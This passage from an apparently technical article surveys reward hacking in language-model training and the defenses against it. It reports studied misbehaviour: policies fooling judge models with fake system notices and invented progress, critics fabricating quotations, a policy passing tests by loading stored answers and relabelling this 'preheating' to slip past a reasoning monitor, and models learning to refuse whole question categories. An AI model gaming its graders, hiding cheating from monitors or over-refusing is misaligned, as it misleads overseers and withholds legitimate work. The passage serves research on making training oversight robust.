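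The limit also has to hold when the policy ignores the required format. Lyu and colleagues asked for a number in a marked box and meant the judge to compare it with a reference. If the policy left out the box, the judge received the last 1,000 characters of the response, more than enough room for a fake system notice. None of the 14 planted patterns included a filled box, so a rule that passed only boxed whole numbers to the judge would have stopped them all. But a short program can compare two whole numbers, so with that rule and a reference answer, the developer would no longer need a judge.

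Removing self-praise is a milder restriction. In *Gaming the Judge*, making the agent sound more competent raised false positives by 5 to 10 points, much less than inventing progress did. A filter for self-praise would not remove invented progress, the more effective tactic. It would probably also have missed the stock passages in Wahi's system, which contained professional vocabulary but no self-praise.

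A developer can go further and have another model rewrite each answer in neutral language before the judge sees it. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment on a policy trained against a model that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from the wording. The remaining 57% could be real improvement or errors that survive rephrasing. The rewriting model must also read the original text, and it might tidy up a bad argument or fail to convey a good one.

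A reference answer gives the judge something definite to check, but its usefulness depends on how answers are compared with it. *Checking the Checkers* found that four versions of widely used mathematics checkers recognized between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A judge model can be more flexible about wording, but that flexibility gives the policy more ways to mislead it.

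The reference can also be wrong. In Wahi's system, a data-processing fault had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, so a contract without the required tax clauses was labeled "compliant". The agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the judge marked it wrong, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The judge had applied its reference correctly, so a more careful judge would have made the same mistake.

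Flattery doesn't work on test suites, but they can accept incorrect code. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated attacker that searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Deliberately searching for such patches is a harsher test than ordinary training, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the share of reward going to programs that only a weak test suite accepted did not grow during training in any of three model families. Close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where the researchers could have predicted the problem. Training therefore kept rewarding bugs on particular tasks, even though the average looked harmless.

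Formal mathematics offers the strictest check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Persuasive prose has no effect on it. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the kernel does not check whether the statement captures the problem someone wanted solved. Whoever translates the problem may leave out a condition or write "natural numbers" where the problem meant integers. Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a valid proof could answer a different question. People still have to read the statement, but if they finalize it before training starts, the policy cannot influence that reading.

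All these restrictions require a way to describe success without the policy's own words. If the policy writes a letter about an awkward matter, a program can check the names and dates. But tact depends on how the letter affects a reader, so an evaluator has to read it in full, and a policy that has learned to please that evaluator can do so through the letter itself.

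## What protects an evaluator where separation cannot?

A developer can still help an evaluator that has to read a whole letter by adding a critic that points out the letter's faults, correcting the evaluator when the policy's outputs reveal its mistakes, or limiting how far the policy trains against it. Most of these defenses have reduced exploitation in at least one experiment, but each depends on an assumption that can fail, and some fixes have made matters worse.

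### Adding a critic

The judge in Wang's run missed that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31. One sentence pointing this out would probably have changed the verdict, because a sum is easy to check once you know where to look. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model earns reward when the judge rejects the answer, so training encourages it to point out such errors.

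Kenton and colleagues trained a policy this way, with the same mathematics problems and the same weaker judge as in their run without a critic. Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver reasoned privately, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a short critique.
3. The frozen judge read everything except the private reasoning and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
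4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, $r$, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$.

One model served as both policy and critic, and each round of training updated it in both roles. As the policy gets better at writing convincing solutions, the critic should therefore get better at finding mistakes in them. The judge doesn't have to keep up in the same way, as long as it can recognize a mistake when the critic points it out.

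On unseen problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. Two points is a small gain from four runs with a critic and three without, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent.

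The critic made a more important difference after the peak, when accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable without it. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. A developer who has no true answers can't tell when the peak has passed, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

The critic also kept the judge working through the solution step by step. Without the critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

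Simpler changes didn't achieve this. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. Using critics that weren't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

The judge also reads the critique, which gives the policy a second way to mislead it. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques. Instead of accepting wrong answers, the judge was now rejecting correct ones. If it rejects nearly every answer, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the solver can't learn from it.

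Kenton and colleagues addressed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. At 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated again, although the solver's accuracy did not drop. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless designers restrict it. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

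The incentive behind this remains as the solver improves. At peak accuracy, about three quarters of the solver's answers were right, and the critic could earn reward on those only if the judge made a mistake. In one version, the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to attack.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic easily swayed it by fabricating quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Giving the solver a chance to reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the normal judge's, but the argument became no more honest, and the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

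Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and published it on LessWrong in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation got worse. Wells and colleagues used a different model and an easier dataset, and they limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens because it could already solve most of the problems. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure until they imposed a word limit, so the two results are more similar than they seem.

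It is also hard to train a critic to be persuasive only when it is right. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. These tests were all in mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. A tactless letter may contain no such error, and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound complaint from a merely persuasive one.

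### Combining evaluators

A developer can also train several preference models on the same kind of data and give full reward only to answers that all of them like. One way is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n) - \lambda \cdot \text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

Another way to combine several models' scores is to use the lowest. If three models score an answer at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.7 but the lowest score is 0.3, so an answer that fools only two of them earns little. If all three give a bad answer 0.9, each of these methods also gives it 0.9.

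Combining preference models, like using a panel of judges, works only if the models make different mistakes, and models fitted to the same choices often don't. WARM, which averages the parameters of several preference models, failed to limit the bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. All the models had learned from the same tampered comparisons, so the average included no untampered model. A policy also learned to fool Zhou's panel, even though its judges came from three companies.

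Making evaluators agree more doesn't make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a panel of five judge models scored items from three benchmarks with human labels. Claude Opus 5.5, which couldn't see those labels, rewrote the scoring instructions to make them clearer. The judges then agreed more often with one another, but no more often with the human labels. A developer who used agreement among the judges to decide when the panel was ready would have been misled.

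### Correcting the evaluator during training

A preference model is trained on outputs from an earlier policy, and it becomes less reliable as the current policy's outputs grow less like them. The obvious remedy is to collect the new outputs, have people label them, and refit the model.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for counseling and for writing short stories. With a fixed preference model as the only reward, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining a preference model on the bad habits the researchers had discovered didn't prevent reward hacking either.

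Their own method leaves the preference model alone and adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to reward. It can add one habit at a time to a list, and a smaller judge model then checks every output against the list. The reward becomes

$$r(x, y) = R(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed habits found in } y)$$

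Baldo and colleagues measured quality with outside benchmarks:

| Reward | Counseling, best → final | Stories, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller. However, they can only cover habits that the larger model flags as bad, and the most common habits continued at low rates. The smaller judge also becomes part of the reward source, so a policy could learn to hide a habit from it.

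Automated searches can target an evaluator's faults more directly. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called ARES, which finds cases where both the policy and the preference model fail, uses them to repair the preference model, and then resumes training the policy. The survey also reports that updating an evaluator can help, but that recovery depends on the policy's training history.

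An experiment with coding tests shows why the history matters. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 256 software tasks with loopholes such as editable tests and exposed answers. When a solution passed by suspicious means, the policy kept its reward, but a repair model proposed a change to the test environment. The change took effect only if it left the task intact, made the suspicious solution fail, and still let a known good solution pass.

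These conditions protect honest solutions from false alarms. If a suspicious solution is valid, no fair change could fail it while passing another valid solution. Two runs produced 448 false alarms, and the checks rejected every repair those alarms prompted.

Without a defense, the policy cheated in 36.9% of its attempts over the whole run, and afterwards it could honestly solve 21.7% of unseen tasks within eight attempts. With repairs during training, those figures were 0.06% and 46.7%. When Lu and colleagues started repairs on a policy that had already learned to cheat, cheating on the repaired tasks dropped from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on unseen tasks with the loopholes left open.

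These were test suites, which give the same result every time someone replays a solution. A developer could test a revised judge similarly, by checking that it rejects the old trick and still accepts trusted good answers. But a persuasive style is harder to test for than a single "{", which is easy to replay, because the style can appear in countless different answers.

### Penalizing drift and stopping early

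Developers can leave the evaluator as it is and limit how far the policy moves. A *drift penalty* subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives the policy that would do best under this combined objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If one answer earns one point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, so even a very rare trick could take over. Raising $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and shrinks the factor, but this weakens good changes as well as bad ones. If a trick and a correct solution earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays what it was in the starting policy.

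That formula describes the result of unlimited training. Real runs stop sooner, so a penalty can still help by delaying cheating. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, cheating surged at step 83 with a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, compared with step 72 without one. Over the last ten steps, the policy with the penalty cheated in 67% of attempts, about as often as the policy without it, and solved hardly any more unseen tasks. This fits what Gao and colleagues found with preference models.

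Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves copies of the policy during training and keeps the best one. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run, this would have kept a policy that scored 3.69 instead of the one that scored 3.37. It would not have matched the 3.92 that the policy reached with added penalties, because stopping prevents the decline but doesn't improve the policy further.

To choose the best copy, a developer also needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't exploiting. The reward won't work, since it was still rising. A second judge may not work either. Liu and colleagues found that their reference judge gave higher and higher scores to a policy that had learned to mislead it.

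### When a fix backfires

Penalizing a visible sign of cheating can remove the sign without stopping the cheating. Lu and colleagues had a monitor, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, read each solution along with the policy's reasoning, and they gave the policy no reward if the monitor detected cheating. The policy cheated in 39.6% of attempts over the run, slightly more than with no defense, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the cheats.

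The policy had learned to describe its cheating as ordinary engineering. In one case it loaded stored answers from the project's files and called this "preheating" a cache. The share of passing solutions in which the code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% at the start to 32.2%. The monitor had therefore made the reasoning less informative for anyone else checking it.

Hiding the reasoning and comments from the monitor nearly eliminated the cheating, but without that context the monitor flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. It penalized about 86 valid solutions for every real cheat it caught. The trained policy solved 39.2% of unseen tasks, well above the result with no defense but below the 46.7% solved with repairs. Repairs also avoid teaching the policy to conceal cheating, because a solution that triggers a repair keeps its reward.

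Penalties can also push a policy toward another bad answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* concerns models that answer questions from supplied passages and can earn reward by copying sentences instead of writing an answer. A penalty for copying drove the policy away from the passages, and it started to refuse questions. The paper argues that a stronger penalty would only have driven it further away.

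A bonus for formatting can reward wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a tidy layout earns another 0.2. On a problem it can't solve, the policy can still earn the 0.2, so training teaches it to lay out wrong answers neatly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends multiplying the two scores instead of adding them, so that layout earns nothing unless the answer is right. This works if a program checks the answer. If a judge checks it instead, any wrong answer that fools the judge also earns the bonus.

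Editing an evaluator to value formatting less can later have the opposite effect. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers made this edit to a preference model, and at first it encouraged policies to use less formatting. By step 400, in the runs with a weak drift penalty, the incentive had reversed for all three policies tested, with the edited model favoring formatting compared with a control. The researchers don't know why, and they ran this analysis only after seeing the results. They now recommend measuring the incentive again partway through training.

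### Auditing before training

A developer can look for an evaluator's weak points before any policy trains against it. Lyu and colleagues did this by estimating exposure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Their audits took about 12 of the project's 242 hours of graphics card time. An audit can also give some reassurance. One candidate judge, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. They calculated that the most successful pattern would earn fewer than 0.17 rewards per step, far too few to take hold in a run of the length they used, and didn't train against that judge.

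The audit covers only patterns someone has thought to test, and the starting policy may not yet produce the ones that matter later. Lu and colleagues tried repairing their tests before training, using only the cheats that the starting policy could find. This fixed 9 of the 256 tasks, and the policy then cheated about as much as it did with no defense. When they also copied the repairs to similar tasks, they secured 192 tasks and cheating almost disappeared. An early audit can therefore be enough if its findings carry over to similar tasks.

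An overall false-positive rate, like overall accuracy, can hide whether a judge's errors follow a pattern. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows mathematically that accepting more kinds of wrong answer on each problem raises the false-positive rate without making any one kind more likely to spread. It also shows that each time the judge rejects a wrong answer, that kind of answer becomes less likely, so a trick that works on only a few problems may die out. The derivation uses simplifying assumptions the models in the paper's own experiments don't meet, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the outcome.

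A judge's errors about a whole category of question also spread to new questions in that category. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, report 814 training runs in which models either answered factual questions from memory or declined to answer. If a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorized it for that question only. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, so an audit needs to report errors by category.

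Yue and Vance also found that their models could be trained without a judge. They rewarded a model for giving whichever answer was most common among its own samples from before training. The model earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key, and it kept answering questions about former capitals. The method needs short answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't help with the letter.

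An audit's sample can also be too small, or include the same examples used to tune the judge. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 software projects until its scores exactly matched senior engineers' scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, the judge matched the reference scores 51.9% of the time. If it still matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores for those 39, which were supplied by another model that had been calibrated against the engineers.

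Wahi rewrote the judge's criteria over four rounds, and none of the rewrites improved the judge's performance on the full set. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28. A gain of five projects is small, but the change is easy to make and doesn't require anyone to anticipate a particular trick.

### Auditing during training

The most direct check on an evaluator is to keep comparing its verdicts with trusted ones. A developer can draw a random sample of the answers it accepts and have experts judge them carefully. If a share $h$ of accepted answers uses a new trick, a sample of $n$ contains at least one with probability

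$$1 - (1 - h)^n$$

If 2% of accepted answers contain a trick, labeling 50 of them gives a 64% chance of including at least one that does, and labeling 150 gives a 95% chance. But an expert who sees a single wrong answer may take it for an ordinary mistake. To show that the evaluator is getting worse, the developer has to compare its error rate with the rate in an earlier sample, which takes more labels.

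Trusted labels can also correct the reward. Lu and colleagues tested a method that applied a trusted checker to 30% of outputs, mostly on problems where few attempts passed. Cheating fell to 0.17%, and the policy solved 40.0% of unseen tasks. The method took 12,160 checks, which is practical when the checker is a program. If an expert had to read a letter for each check, at five minutes per letter, the reading would take about 1,000 hours. Hurrying could make the labels less reliable, since the raters in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong answers when they had only a few minutes for each.

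Reading outputs can reveal faults even without labeling them all. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that examining what the policy did exposed many flaws in the training tasks, including some that code review had missed. The developers fixed leaks of answers, scoring criteria or hidden test names in 60 task environments, and failures of judge models in 11. Some of those judges had timed out or replied without giving a verdict. Recording such failures as zeros can bias training, because some kinds of output cause them more often than others.

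A developer without trusted labels can check whether the score responds to things that shouldn't matter. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma alter features such as formatting without changing the content, and compare the effect with that of real improvements. Across 15 reinforcement learning environments, 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases of gaming, and they found 81.7% of all such cases. The method suits tricks of presentation, but would be less useful for the pictures answer, because 31 would be wrong in any format.

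The defenses differ in what they assume and in whether they need trusted labels:

| Defense | What it assumes | Does it need trusted labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge can recognize a mistake that a critic points out, and limits keep the critic from misleading it | No, except to confirm that it works |
| Several evaluators | Their mistakes differ | No, beyond the data used to build them |
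| Refitting a preference model | New labels are accurate and arrive before a habit becomes established | Yes |
| Penalties added during training | Another model notices the bad habits, and the policy can't hide them | No |
| Repairing tests during training | Someone can replay the cheat and check the repair against a good solution | A few known good solutions, or outputs that pass other checks |
| Drift penalty | The starting policy seldom uses the trick, and good answers don't require much change | No |
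| Early stopping | Some outside measure shows when quality starts to fall | Yes, or a benchmark that the policy isn't exploiting |
| Exposure audit | The auditor already knows which patterns to test | No, if the patterns contain no real answer |
| Trusted checks on a sample | The sample is large enough, and the experts aren't fooled | Yes |
| Altering irrelevant features | The trick lies in the presentation, not the content | No |
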